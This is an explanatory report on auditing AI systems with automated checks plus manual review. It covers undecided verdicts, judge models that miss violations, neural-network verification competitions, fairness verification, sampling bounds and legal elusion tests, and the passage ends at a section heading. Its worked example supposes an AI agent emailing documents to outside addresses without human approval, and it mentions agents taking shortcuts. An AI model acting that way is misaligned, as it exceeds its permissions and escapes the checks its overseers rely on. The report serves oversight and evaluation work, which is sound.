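# Partial Verification of AI Systems: Combining Automated and Manual Checks

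## What automated checks leave undecided

Partial verification of an AI system is an audit in which automated checks assess most of the system's behaviour, people examine part of the rest, and the auditor states a conclusion about the whole system. It draws on formal verification, which proves properties of programs mathematically, and on financial auditing, where accountants routinely give an opinion on a company's books after inspecting only some of the entries. AI systems produce far more material than anyone can read, and the programs that can process all of it do not always return an answer.

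Suppose a company has an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as email and a code interpreter. The agent may not send a document to an outside address unless a person has approved the document first, and the company wants to know how often it breaks this rule. The rule is the *specification*, the statement of what the system must do, and a run in which the agent breaks it is a *violation*. The company has 10,000 test runs on file, each with a *transcript*, the full record of messages, tool calls and results. Each run is a *case*, the unit that the audit judges. In other audits, a case might be a region of possible inputs or a single claim made by an AI system. The company applies an *automated check*, any program or model that judges cases without a person, to all 10,000 runs. The check passes 9,400, fails 100 and leaves 500 undecided.

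Those 500 undecided cases are the *residual*. *Coverage* is the share of all cases on which the check gave a definite verdict, here 9,500 of 10,000, or 95 percent. It does not measure whether those verdicts were right, so a check that guessed every time would have 100 percent coverage.

### Why undecided is neither a pass nor a fail

A pass means the check found that the run followed the rule, and a fail means it found a violation. An undecided verdict means the check could not establish whether the run followed the rule, so the agent may have behaved well or badly.

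Han (2026) makes this idea precise in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail*, a study of how to diagnose faults in teams of AI agents. The verdict depends on every complete course of events that could have produced the records. If all of them break the rule, the records support a violation. If none of them does, the records rule it out. If only some do, the correct verdict is "unknown", because either of the others would be a guess.

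Counting the 500 undecided runs as passes would put the agent's violation rate at 1 percent, and counting them as fails would put it at 6 percent. Leaving them out gives 100 violations in 9,500 runs, or about 1.05 percent, but that figure holds for the whole set only if violations are about as common in the undecided runs as in the others. There is little reason to assume this. A run may be hard to check because it was long or odd, and an agent could plausibly go wrong more often in such runs.

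Jeon (2026), in *Silent Success*, describes a real release gate (an automated test that software must pass before it ships) that dropped such cases. Nobody had set up one of the gate's databases, so every check that used it stopped with an error. The gate discarded those checks, found no violations among the rest and reported a pass. It had run neither of its two tests for false alarms and only six of its eight consistency tests. The problem lasted about two weeks.

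Jeon's repair added a third value, "unable to determine", and compared the number of checks that had run with the number that should have run. The comparison matters for coverage too, which should be measured against all the cases the audit set out to judge. If only the cases that produced a result are counted, coverage will always look complete. In the repaired gate, an undetermined result blocks the release. That is a sensible policy for shipping software, but an undecided case is still not a violation, and an audit that reports a violation rate has to count the two separately.

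### Three causes

The first cause is that the computation runs out of time or precision. This is easiest to see in the formal verification of neural networks, where a typical problem consists of a network that reads handwritten digits, one image, and a small amount by which each pixel may change. The tool must either prove that no permitted change alters the network's answer or find one that does. There are far too many altered images to try one by one, so many tools calculate a range that is certain to contain every output the network could give for them. If the whole range is acceptable, the property holds. If part of it is not, the range doesn't show whether some image produces a bad output or the range is merely too wide. The tool then splits the set of images into smaller sets, calculates a tighter range for each, and repeats this until it settles the question or reaches the time limit.

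An annual competition for these tools does not penalize them for leaving a question undecided. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is more than 93.75 percent likely to be right.

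More computing can often fix this cause. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the makers of one entrant, PyRAT, write that it always reaches a true or false result "given enough time" for networks built from a simple and common unit called a ReLU. That may take more computing than anyone will pay for. More time also doesn't help in a small range of cases where an input is very close to the boundary. Because computers round numbers, such an input can break the rule in one implementation of the network and satisfy it in another. The 2026 competition dealt with this by specifying the software and hardware on which the organisers test such inputs, and by giving a separate label to those that break the rule only within a tolerance of 0.0001. This makes the results repeatable but, as Ladner and colleagues accept,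 doesn't establish which implementation is right, so someone still has to decide which arithmetic to accept.

The check in the email audit would be undecided for the same reason if it had to rerun a long program written by the agent to see which file the program attached, and reached its time limit halfway through.

Some cases stay undecided because evidence is missing, and more computing does not help. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through a teaching case with nearly the same rule as the example here. An agent emails an attachment to an outside address. A separate server is supposed to log each approval, but the firm lost that server's log for the hour in question while moving its storage, and the agent's own log contains no record of one. Zhao classes the case as undecidable because a person may have approved the email even though no surviving record shows it.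 For another email in the same case, the server's log is complete and contains no approval, so Zhao classes that email as a violation.

Computing can't help because different histories can leave identical files. Suppose a person approved the first email in one history and nobody did in the other. Any method that reads only those files must give the same answer for both histories, so a definite answer would be wrong in one of them. Another record, such as a backup of the lost log, can help. Often none exists, and then a fix benefits only future runs. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that one field missing from the design of a log can make a whole class of rules uncheckable, however many events the log contains. Zhao therefore advises auditors to name the record that would have settled the case and to report a lost log as a finding in its own right.

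The last cause is a specification that people can read in more than one way. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a grader choosing the better of two answers to a question about how to get to campus. Answer A offers two ways of travelling and mentions cost, while Answer B recommends one way in a few words. The scoring guide rewards all four qualities but does not fix their weights. A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 with one permitted set of weights, and B wins by the same margin with another, so there is no winner even when every fact about the answers is available. Pan and colleagues argue that better reasoning cannot supply the missing rule, and that whoever does supply it should declare it, so that readers can tell which verdicts followed from the original guide and which needed the addition.

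The email rule has gaps of this sort. If a person approves a document and the agent then corrects a spelling mistake before sending it, the rule doesn't specify whether the corrected version counts as approved. More computing power or more detailed logs won't settle the question. Whoever is responsible for the rule has to decide, and reasonable people may decide differently. After that, the check can apply the decision to every similar run.

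An undecided verdict does not by itself show why the check failed to decide. *AgentDecept* (2026), a set of tests for deceptive behaviour by AI agents, collects three separate automated judgments of each run and records "uncertain" when the votes tie or too few are valid. A split vote might come from a vague rule, a gap in the transcript, or an unreliable judge. If no judgment comes back in usable form, the run gets a separate label, "judge error". *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, similarly requires a reason with each inconclusive result and uses a different label for anything that nobody evaluated. Recording the cause saves work later, because reviewers can skip transcripts whose decisive log no longer exists.

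### Two jobs for human reviewers

How much work remains for people depends on how far they can trust the 9,400 passes. A *sound check* never passes a case that violates the stated specification. The range method described above is sound because the calculated range contains every real output, so if the whole range is acceptable, the real outputs are too. A program that always returns "undecided" is also sound, so the difficulty is combining soundness with high coverage. Even when a method is sound, a program that implements it can have bugs. ACT's developers, who also entered the competition, compare its calculated ranges with the network's actual outputs on sample inputs to catch such bugs.

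For most questions about a language model agent, nobody has a sound check with useful coverage, so auditors turn to a *judge model*, a language model that scores or labels the output of another AI system. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations, warn that such models sometimes report content that is plainly not in the transcript. A judge model that wrongly reports an approval will pass a run that it should have failed, which leaves a *hidden violation*, one that the automated check passed by mistake.

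Automated checks can also pass ambiguous cases without flagging them. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a judge model must decide whether a borderline case fits the criterion even when the key terms have several accepted meanings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) similarly notes that an ambiguous item can have more than one correct rating. So the residual may understate how much of the specification is unclear.

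Reviewers in the email audit therefore have two jobs. One is to settle the residual, the 500 runs with no answer. The other is to look for hidden violations among the 9,400 passes. With a sound check the second job falls away. With a judge model it does not, and work on the first contributes nothing to it: reviewers could settle all 500 undecided runs, bring coverage up to 100 percent, and leave every hidden violation where it was. (The check can also fail a run by mistake, but there are only 100 fails and people can read them all.)

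The usual way to do the first job is *escalation*, which means passing a case to a stronger check or to a person when confidence in the automated verdict is low. *AgentDecept* flags a run for review when, among other triggers, the judgments are not unanimous or their average stated confidence is below 0.8. A flag means only that a person should review the run, so an audit that counts flags as completed reviews overstates its manual work. Escalation is a poor way to find hidden violations, because a judge model can give a wrong verdict with high confidence. Dubois and colleagues tell auditors to read some of the runs in which the automated check found nothing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators compare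 automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

### Random samples and targeted review

Reviewers with time to check only a few hundred of the 9,400 passes can choose them in two ways. In a *targeted review*, they pick runs that look suspicious or difficult. For example, Dubois and colleagues suggest runs that succeeded in surprisingly few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut. In a *random audit sample*, they draw runs at random with known probabilities so they can estimate a rate from what they find.

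Targeted review is usually the better way to find violations if the grounds for suspicion are sound, but it can't show how common violations are. Suppose reviewers read the 50 most suspicious passes and find 10 hidden violations. Because those 50 were chosen for looking suspicious, the result doesn't imply that a fifth of all 9,400 passes are wrong. If the 50 had been drawn at random, a fifth would be a reasonable first estimate. A random sample can still contain unusually many or few violations by chance, so auditors add a *confidence bound*, a limit on the unknown rate computed by a method that is right in a stated share of repeated samples.

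The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States, includes this distinction in its rules. Under *AS 1105*, an auditor may pick out items that are suspicious, unusual or prone to error, but this does not count as audit sampling, and the auditor may not project the results to the entire population. For audit sampling, *AS 2315* requires that every item have an opportunity to be selected. This report's definition of a random audit sample is stricter because it also requires the selection probabilities to be known. Auditors can combine the two methods by examining the riskiest items in full and sampling from the rest.

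The same standard covers two problems that also arise in AI audits. The first is that a sample of recorded items cannot reveal unrecorded ones, so even reading all 10,000 transcripts will not expose a run that was never recorded. The second is that the auditor may be unable to examine a sampled item because its documents are missing. The auditor can leave that item unexamined if the overall conclusion would hold even if the item were wrong. Otherwise, the auditor should look for other evidence.

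## What formal proof guarantees when some cases stay undecided

Every case that a sound check passes satisfies the specification as written, but the check doesn't show whether the specification captures what people meant. An auditor can use such a check to calculate the worst overall result that the undecided cases could produce. Researchers have made the most progress on this with small neural networks, where a tool can analyze every possible input rather than a set of recorded runs.

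### Splitting the inputs into regions

In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) try to prove that a network is fair in one narrow sense. If two people differ only in a protected attribute such as race, sex or age, the network must give both the same answer. A violation is a pair of such people who get different answers. They used their tool, also called Fairify, to check 25 networks that predict whether a bank's client will accept an offer, whether a borrower is a good risk, or whether a person earns more than $50,000.

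Fairify divides the range of each attribute into chunks, and each combination of chunks forms a region. One region of the income data contains people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week, with similar limits on the other attributes. For each region, the tool removes the neurons that no input in the region can activate, then gives the smaller network to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. Here the constraints describe a violation, so if the solver finds a solution, the region is refuted and the solution is a concrete pair of people. If the solver shows that no solution exists, the region is proved. If it runs for 100 seconds without an answer, the region is unknown. In the example region, the solver took about 21 seconds to find two 89-year-olds, identical except for race, whom the network classified differently.

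If the tool refutes one region, the whole network fails the specification, which forbids even one such pair. A proof for one region covers only the people inside it, so the tool has to prove every region to certify the whole network.

Refuting a network is therefore much easier than certifying one. Fairify reached a verdict on 19 of the 25 networks within 30 minutes each, and all 19 broke the rule. For one income network, it had decided only seven of 16,000 regions, but four of those contained a violation, which was enough to refute the network. The overall verdict also doesn't show how many regions contain violations. Fairify decided all 201 regions for two of the credit networks and found violations in 195 regions of one and two regions of the other, but both count as unfair.

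When Fairify's solver ran out of time, the tool also removed neurons that had stayed inactive on 1,000 simulated inputs, and tried again. This produced an answer in about a fifth of the attempts. But a neuron that never fired in the simulation might still fire on some other input, so a proof obtained this way holds for the reduced network and not necessarily for the original. Biswas and Rajan respond that developers can deploy the reduced network instead. An auditor who has to judge the original should treat regions proved this way as undecided.

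### From regions to shares

A region is refuted as soon as it contains a single bad pair, so 195 refuted regions out of 201 does not mean a violation rate of 97 percent. In *FairQuant*, Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) reran Fairify on the same credit network and got 194 refuted regions. Each had one counterexample, out of more than 435 trillion possible individuals overall, which left nearly everyone in those regions undecided.

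Their own tool, FairQuant, uses a stricter definition. It counts a region as refuted only if the network gives different answers to every pair in it, and as proved only if the network gives the same answer to every pair. It treats any other region as undecided and splits it further.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a tiny hiring network that has three inputs: an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and years of experience from 0 to 5. That makes 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. The network accepts an applicant if its output is above 0. FairQuant calculates one range that contains every output for the women and another for the men. If both ranges lie above 0, or both lie below it, every pair gets equal treatment. If one range lies above 0 and the other below, every pair gets unequal treatment.

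At first both ranges include negative and positive values, so the tool splits the applicants by interview score, the input with the most influence on the output. For scores of 4 and 5, the ranges are 1.49 to 2.65 and 1.0 to 2.36. Both are above 0, so the network accepts everyone with those scores, which proves 12 of the 30 pairs. Another split proves the six pairs with a score of 3. At this point the tool has proved 60 percent of the pairs and refuted none. The other 40 percent, the 12 pairs with scores of 1 and 2, are still undecided.

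This network is small enough to check by hand. It treats six of the 30 pairs differently, all of them among the undecided pairs, so the true violation rate is 20 percent. One of the six is a violation only because an output of exactly 0 counts as a rejection.

Kim and colleagues prove that the share of inputs FairQuant certifies is never more than the share the network actually treats fairly, and that the share it refutes is never more than the share the network treats unfairly. This holds for the same reason that the range method is sound. A range that is too wide can leave a region undecided but can't make the tool decide it wrongly. The undecided share can therefore only shrink as the tool keeps splitting.

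FairQuant's results on 32 real networks varied widely. For one credit network, it proved the property for 99.8 percent of inputs in about a second, so at most 0.2 percent can be violations. For one of the income networks, it proved only 19 percent, refuted nothing and left 81 percent undecided. For seven networks that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, it decided every input, which gives an exact violation rate for each network, ranging from 1.8 to 2.7 percent.

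A network with a refuted share of zero can still contain violations. FairQuant found individual violations in all 32 networks, yet its refuted share was zero for 25 of them because it found no region in which every pair was a violation. Its stopping rule contributes to this. After 15 splits, the tool starts testing up to ten random inputs in each region, and if it finds a violation, it stops splitting that region and leaves it undecided. Some undecided regions therefore contain violations the tool has already found, so in this case the undecided inputs are worse than the rest.

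According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools in the 2025 round of the annual verification competition have converged on faster versions of the same loop of calculating ranges and splitting. The winner, α,β-CROWN, added a step that discards parts of a region once it has settled them, and its developers report that this can cut running time by more than half on some control problems. These tools give one answer for each problem and don't calculate shares within it, so an auditor who wants a rate has to count across problems.

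### The interval for the violation rate

FairQuant's two guarantees lead to a simple bound that applies to any audit whose check makes no errors. Let *p* be the share of cases that the check proved, *r* the share it refuted and *u* the share it left undecided, so that *p* + *r* + *u* = 1. Let *v* be the true violation rate. Every refuted case is a violation, so *v* is at least *r*. No proved case is a violation, so *v* is at most 1 − *p*, which equals *r* + *u*. Therefore

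*r* ≤ *v* ≤ *r* + *u*.

In the email audit, 100 of the 10,000 runs failed and 500 stayed undecided, so the violation rate is between 1 and 6 percent if the check made no errors. Both figures are consistent with the check's output. The interval needs no confidence level because the check covered every run rather than a sample, and it holds regardless of why the runs stayed undecided.

The width of the interval equals the share of runs that are undecided. Each undecided run that a reviewer settles correctly narrows the interval by 0.01 percentage points, lowering the upper bound if the run is clean and raising the lower bound if it is a violation. If reviewers settle 200 of the 500 undecided runs and find 10 violations, there are then 110 known violations and 300 runs still undecided, so the violation rate is between 1.1 and 4.1 percent.

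How much manual review is worth doing depends on the decision the audit has to support. If the company will accept a violation rate of up to 10 percent, no one needs to read a transcript. If its limit is 0.5 percent, the agent has already failed. If its limit is 3 percent, or 300 runs, reviewers would have to find at least 300 clean runs among the 500 undecided runs to show that the agent meets it, or at least 201 violations to show that it doesn't.

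A wrong pass can make the upper end of the range too low. If 94 of the 9,400 passes, or 1 percent, were hidden violations, the upper end would be 6.94 percent. A sound check protects against wrong passes but not against wrong fails, which can make the lower end too high. The lower end is still usually easier to defend, because a refutation often comes with a concrete example that someone can rerun.

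### What happens when undecided cases are left out

The verification competition can be used to test this arithmetic, because several tools work on the same problems and sometimes one tool settles them all. In 2025 the largest set of problems in the main track, safeNLP, had 1,080 cases. Each concerns a small network that classifies sentences, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The network receives a sentence as 30 numbers. A case is a box in that 30-dimensional space, drawn around reworded versions of one sentence, and it is a violation if the network misclassifies at least one point in the box.

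α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 cases and found violations in 647, or 59.9 percent. The table compares this with what an auditor would have concluded from three of the other tools, using the counts that Kaulen and colleagues report.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Other | Violation rate if the rest are dropped | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 433 | 647 | 0 | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| PyRAT | 331 | 647 | 102 | 66.2% | 59.9–69.4% |
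| NNV | 172 | 176 | 732 | 50.6% | 16.3–84.1% |
| SobolBox | 795 | 215 | 70 | 21.3% | 19.9–26.4% |

PyRAT found all the violations and ran out of time only on clean cases. Dropping its 102 undecided cases therefore makes the network look about six points worse than it is, whereas dropping NNV's makes it look nine points better. An auditor with only one of these tools could not have known the direction of the error. Both tools' intervals contain the right answer, although NNV's is too wide to be of much use.

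Leaving out timeouts can overstate robustness, even when there are few of them. Suppose an evaluation reports that 98 percent of cases are robust, after dropping the 1 percent on which the verifier timed out. The true figure is between 97.0 and 98.0 percent. If the evaluation had dropped 5 percent, the true figure could be anywhere from 93.1 to 98.1 percent. It can fall much further below the reported rate than above it, because a rate close to 100 percent has little room to rise. Leaving out timeouts can also change which method appears better. If two methods score 98 and 96 percent and each result leaves out 5 percent of the cases, the second method may be the better one.

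Fixing this takes no extra work. If an evaluation reports how many cases were proved, refuted and undecided, any reader can calculate the interval, whatever headline figure the evaluation uses.

### When the check is wrong

SobolBox's interval runs from about 20 to 26 percent and misses the true rate by more than 30 points. (Its 70 other cases include 21 that the organisers marked as wrong, but counting these differently would move the upper end by only two points.) The tool tries many well-spread inputs, searches nearby for worse ones, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for at least 362 of the cases that SobolBox passed.

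SobolBox had high coverage, with a definite verdict on more than 93 percent of the cases. NNV decided only 32 percent, so its interval was wide, but the interval was correct, and a narrower one is useful only if the verdicts behind it are right.

Even tools designed to give proofs make some errors. Across the main track, Kaulen and colleagues counted 62 verdicts that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample, 55 of them from SobolBox. Under the strict rule used for this count, a counterexample had to break the property when the organisers reran it. They also scored the results under a looser rule that accepted counterexamples that missed by no more than a millionth. This rule accepted more counterexamples, which contradicted more of the claimed proofs, and the count rose to 495. SobolBox produced 437 of these, and CORA, NNV, NeuralSAT and PyRAT together produced the other 58. α,β-CROWN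 had none under either rule.

Such conflicts can go unnoticed, as in one set of 200 image-recognition problems. NNV got credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples, so on at least 19 problems one tool reported a proof and the other a counterexample. The strict scoring penalised neither. NNV's developers note that one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflicts. An audit that took verdicts from both tools without comparing them could have counted the same case as both a pass and a violation.

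The organisers can catch a wrong proof only if another tool produces a counterexample, so a record of no errors is encouraging but doesn't show that every proof was correct. Two sets of problems reduce this weakness because their designers knew the answers in advance. One consists of logic puzzles converted into networks, half with a solution and half without. In the other, every problem has a violation, and the designers hid some of the violations to make them hard for ordinary search methods to find.

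The number of undecided cases depends heavily on the tool and the problem. Across 13 of the main track's 16 problem sets, which contain 2,417 cases in total, α,β-CROWN left 99 undecided (4 percent) and PyRAT left 460 (19 percent). The image-recognition set just mentioned accounted for 71 of α,β-CROWN's 99 undecided cases. α,β-CROWN proved 100 other cases in that set and refuted 29, so the property fails in between 14.5 and 50 percent of the set's cases.

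These figures don't predict how a verifier would do in an ordinary audit. The designers of some sets removed the cases that a basic method could prove, which raises the undecided share. On the other hand, the networks are small by current standards. The competition's secondary track includes two transformers, the type of network behind language models, but each has fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their designers cut the number of layers to make verification feasible. For an agent like the one in the email audit, auditors might hope to prove something about a single component, such as the code that blocks unapproved attachments.

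### Passing the residual to another tool

Some undecided cases can go to another automated verifier instead of a person. *Conditional Model Checking* (Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues, 2011) proposed a way for one verifier to continue from where another stopped. The paper deals with ordinary software and with model checkers, tools that explore all the states a program can reach. When a model checker ran out of time or memory, it usually reported only that it had failed, and its partial results were lost. A conditional model checker instead returns a description of the part of the program's behaviour that it has verified. If it verifies all of the behaviour, the result is an ordinary proof.

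One of their examples is a program with two branches. The first counts to a million and then checks that the counter has reached a million. The second multiplies 5 by 6 and checks that the result is at least 5. One kind of analysis tracks general relations between variables, so it can prove the first branch correct without stepping through the loop, but it can't handle the multiplication of two variables. Another kind tracks exact values, so it can compute the product immediately, but it would have to step through the loop a million times. Neither can verify the program alone. If the first analysis reports that only the check on the product remains unproven, the second can analyze just that check, and together they prove the program correct.

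Beyer and colleagues tried combinations of this sort on 44 small programs. Each of the two analyses alone solved 37, one in 3,300 seconds and the other in 7,800. When they ran the exact-value analysis for ten seconds and then, if necessary, the other one, the combination solved all 44 in 790 seconds. In another experiment, the first tool also passed on its description of what it had verified, which helped greatly on some programs. On nine versions of a program called token_ring, running the tools in sequence without passing on the description reached the 15-minute limit with no answer, while passing it on gave an answer in 4 to 40 seconds.

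Most verifiers could not read such a description. Beyer and Wehrheim (2019) describe a solution in *Verification Artifacts in Cooperative Verification*, a survey of ways to make verifiers work together. A tool called a reducer takes the original program and the description, and removes as much as it can of the behaviour that the first verifier has covered, leaving a *residual program*. Because this is a normal program, any other verifier or test generator can work on it without being modified.

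A second verifier lowers the upper end of the interval if it proves part of the residual, and tests raise the lower end if they find violations there. If the tests find no violations, neither end moves unless they covered every possibility, because the untested behaviour is still undecided. For example, an audit that proves 95 percent of its cases and tests the other 5 percent without finding a problem has still proved only 95 percent.

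A description of what has been verified is also more useful to human reviewers than a count. In the email audit, reviewers can do little with "500 undecided". If the report instead reads "All runs verified except those in which the agent attached a file produced by its own code", they know where to look and might find a single fix that settles most of the undecided runs at once. A description can also make hidden assumptions explicit. Beyer and colleagues point out that several well-known verifiers treated computer integers as if they could grow without limit. A conditional verifier can report its result as conditional on no number exceeding the maximum the machine can store.

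### Why a large verified part may mean little

Castaño, Braberman and colleagues (2016), in *Model Checker Execution Reports*, object that these descriptions can mislead. A verifier works with an abstract model of the program, and many paths through that model are infeasible, meaning no real input would make the program follow them. A very long description may therefore cover very few real executions. A short description can also cover a great many.

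They give the example of a test for a function that finds the smallest number in a list. The test program first fills a list with either one number or 20, then calls the function. If the verifier examines at most three rounds of any loop, it covers the one-number list completely. With 20 numbers, it never gets past the loop that fills the list, so it never reaches the function being tested. The verifier finds no errors, and a user who doesn't know about the limit might take this as evidence that the function works.

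Castaño and colleagues propose to report two kinds of concrete example instead, both of which real inputs can produce. One is the beginning of an execution for which the verifier has checked every possible continuation. The other is an execution that goes just beyond what the verifier explored. In the list example, the first kind would show that one-number lists are safe, and the second would show that the verifier stopped while the longer list was still being filled.

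To see whether this would be informative, they ran a verifier on 68 benchmark programs and looked at those it could not settle in 15 minutes. One of the two methods they used left 16 unsettled. By the verifier's own measure of line coverage, 11 of these looked thoroughly examined, with over 85 percent of their lines analysed. But the reports showed that wherever the search for unexplored executions finished, it found some that had not reached the end of the first round of the program's main loop. The search for fully checked behaviour also finished for 13 of the 16 programs, and in 12 of those it found none.

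The evidence is limited because Castaño and colleagues inspected the reports themselves, call their insights anecdotal, and had not yet tested whether other users would benefit. They also attribute the lack of fully checked behaviour partly to the order in which this verifier explores a program, so another tool might do better. Producing a report is itself a verification task and sometimes runs out of time too. Still, the gap between 85 percent of the lines and less than one round of the main loop is large enough to show that the choice of unit matters.

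The same problem affects the shares that FairQuant calculates, which are shares of all possible combinations of attributes. The published results count every combination equally, including ones that hardly anyone has. If many real applicants fall in the 0.2 percent of inputs that FairQuant left undecided for its best credit network, the violation rate among them could be far above 0.2 percent. Kim and colleagues note that the method extends easily to uneven populations. The auditor would weight each region by the share of real applicants in it, and the interval would then apply to those applicants if the weights are right.

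## What a random manual sample can show about unread cases

The interval from *r* to *r* + *u* is valid only if every pass is correct, which a judge model can't guarantee. Reviewers can bound the number of hidden violations by reading a random sample of the 9,400 passes in the email audit.

### When the sample is clean

Suppose reviewers draw *n* passes at random, read them and find no violation. The unread passes may still contain violations that the sample missed by chance. If a share *p* of all passes are hidden violations, one random draw is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* draws are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 draws, that probability is 22 percent if *p* is 0.5 percent, 4.9 percent if *p* is 1 percent, and 0.2 percent if *p* is 2 percent. A clean sample of 300 therefore makes a rate of 2 percent implausible but doesn't rule out 0.5 percent.

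To get a bound, the auditor chooses an acceptable chance of error, α, usually 5 percent, and rules out every rate at which a clean sample would be less likely than that. The highest remaining rate satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = α, which gives

*p* = 1 − α^(1/*n*).

With *n* = 300 and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.99 percent, at a confidence level of 1 − α, or 95 percent.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln α. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about −ln α / *n*. Since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, the bound at 95 percent confidence is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 97.5 percent confidence, the bound is about 3.7/*n*.

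The formula contains the number of cases read but not the number of cases in the set. A clean sample of 300 gives the same bound of 1 percent for 9,400 passes as for 9 million, although 1 percent of 9 million is 90,000 violations. (The formula assumes that each draw is independent. Reviewers who never read the same run twice learn slightly more from each one, so the formula errs on the safe side.)

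A correct upper bound can also be far above the true rate. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, imagine asking 2,400 Canadians whether they received a cancer diagnosis that day. If none did, as is likely, the upper bound for the whole country would be 57,000 diagnoses a day. The actual number is about 617.

### When the sample contains violations

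The same reasoning works if reviewers find violations. If they find *x* among *n* runs, the upper bound is the violation rate at which the chance of finding *x* or fewer equals α. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and most statistical software can calculate it. When violations are rare, the numerator of 3 rises to about 4.7 for one violation and 6.3 for two. One violation in 300 runs therefore raises the bound from 1.0 to 1.6 percent.

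For larger counts, an auditor can count clean runs as successes and use a formula from *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents that reuse their benchmarks. The formula gives the lower limit on the success rate as a percentile of a beta distribution. If 90 of 100 runs are clean, the lower limit on the clean rate at 97.5 percent confidence is 82.4 percent, so the upper limit on the violation rate is 17.6 percent.

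### The email audit worked through

Suppose the company's reviewers read 500 of the 10,000 transcripts. They read all 100 fails and confirm every one. They draw 300 of the 9,400 passes at random and find no violations, then draw 100 of the 500 undecided transcripts at random and find 10 violations.

| Group | Runs | Read | Violations found | Best estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
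| Failed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Undecided | 500 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 88 |
| Passed | 9,400 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 115 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 110 | 150 (1.5%) | 303 (3.0%) |

The best estimate is that each unread group has the same violation rate as its sample. A tenth of the sampled undecided runs were violations, so the estimate for all 500 undecided runs is 50. Adding the 100 confirmed fails gives 150 violations, or 1.5 percent.

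The upper bound combines two samples, and either could be unrepresentative, so the table uses a 97.5 percent bound for each. For the passes, the bound is 1 − 0.025^(1/300), or 1.22 percent, which is about 115 runs. For the undecided runs, it is 17.6 percent of 500, or about 88 runs. Each bound has at most a 2.5 percent chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low is at most 5 percent. The total upper bound of 303 violations, or 3.0 percent, therefore holds with 95 percent confidence. Adding two ordinary 95 percent bounds would give a lower total, 2.8 percent, but would guarantee only 90 percent confidence.

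Of the 203 runs in the uncertain part of the total, 115 come from the passes, where reviewers found no violations. There are 9,400 passes, so even a low rate could mean many violations. If the check were sound, the 115 would fall to zero, and the 95 percent bound would be 1.8 percent.

Suppose the company now pays reviewers to read 400 more transcripts. If they read the remaining undecided runs and find 40 more violations, that group's total is known to be exactly 50, and the whole 5 percent chance of error can be allotted to the bound on the passes. The overall bound then falls to 2.4 percent. If they instead read 400 more passes and find no violations, the overall bound also falls to 2.4 percent, so neither choice is clearly better with these numbers.

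Reading none of the passes would be much worse. If reviewers read the 100 fails and all 500 undecided runs and find 150 violations, the unread passes could still contain anywhere from 0 to 9,400 violations, and the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.5 to 95.5 percent. The company may have good reasons to think the judge model missed far fewer than 9,400 violations, but this review provides no evidence of that.

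### Elusion tests

Lawyers have dealt with a similar problem for years. In many lawsuits, each side must search its own files and hand over the relevant documents. There may be millions of files, so lawyers use search terms or a trained program to pick out the documents likely to be relevant and set the rest aside. In an *elusion test*, reviewers read a random sample of the documents set aside. The share that is relevant is the elusion rate, which corresponds to the rate of hidden violations among cases that passed the automated check.

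Samples often contain about 2,400 documents. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, trace this to a calculation in which 2,399 documents give a margin of error of two percentage points, and call the result an "odd fixation" on that number. That margin is large when relevant documents are rare, because in a collection of half a million it equals 10,000 documents.

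In a patent dispute with O2COOL, the company Deal Genius read 2,397 of the 590,706 documents it had set aside and found two that were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08 percent. Favro, the court-appointed special master, estimated in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023) that about 530 relevant documents remained in the set, which had by then grown to 662,502. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, a 95 percent interval for that estimate would be wide, from roughly 70 to 2,000.

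Favro questioned the test's reliability because a new search term had turned up 28 relevant documents, none of which were in the sample. This is weak evidence against the test, because a sample of one document in 246 would miss all 28 about 89 percent of the time. Favro's stronger concern is that a low rate of relevant documents in a very large set can still leave many behind, and the production that the test was meant to check had contained only 54 documents.

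For this reason, lawyers usually care more about *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. An AI audit can also report recall. In the email audit, the check flagged 100 runs, and the best estimate of total violations is 150, so the check's estimated recall is 67 percent. At the upper bound of 303 violations, recall would be 33 percent.

### Repeating the test until it passes

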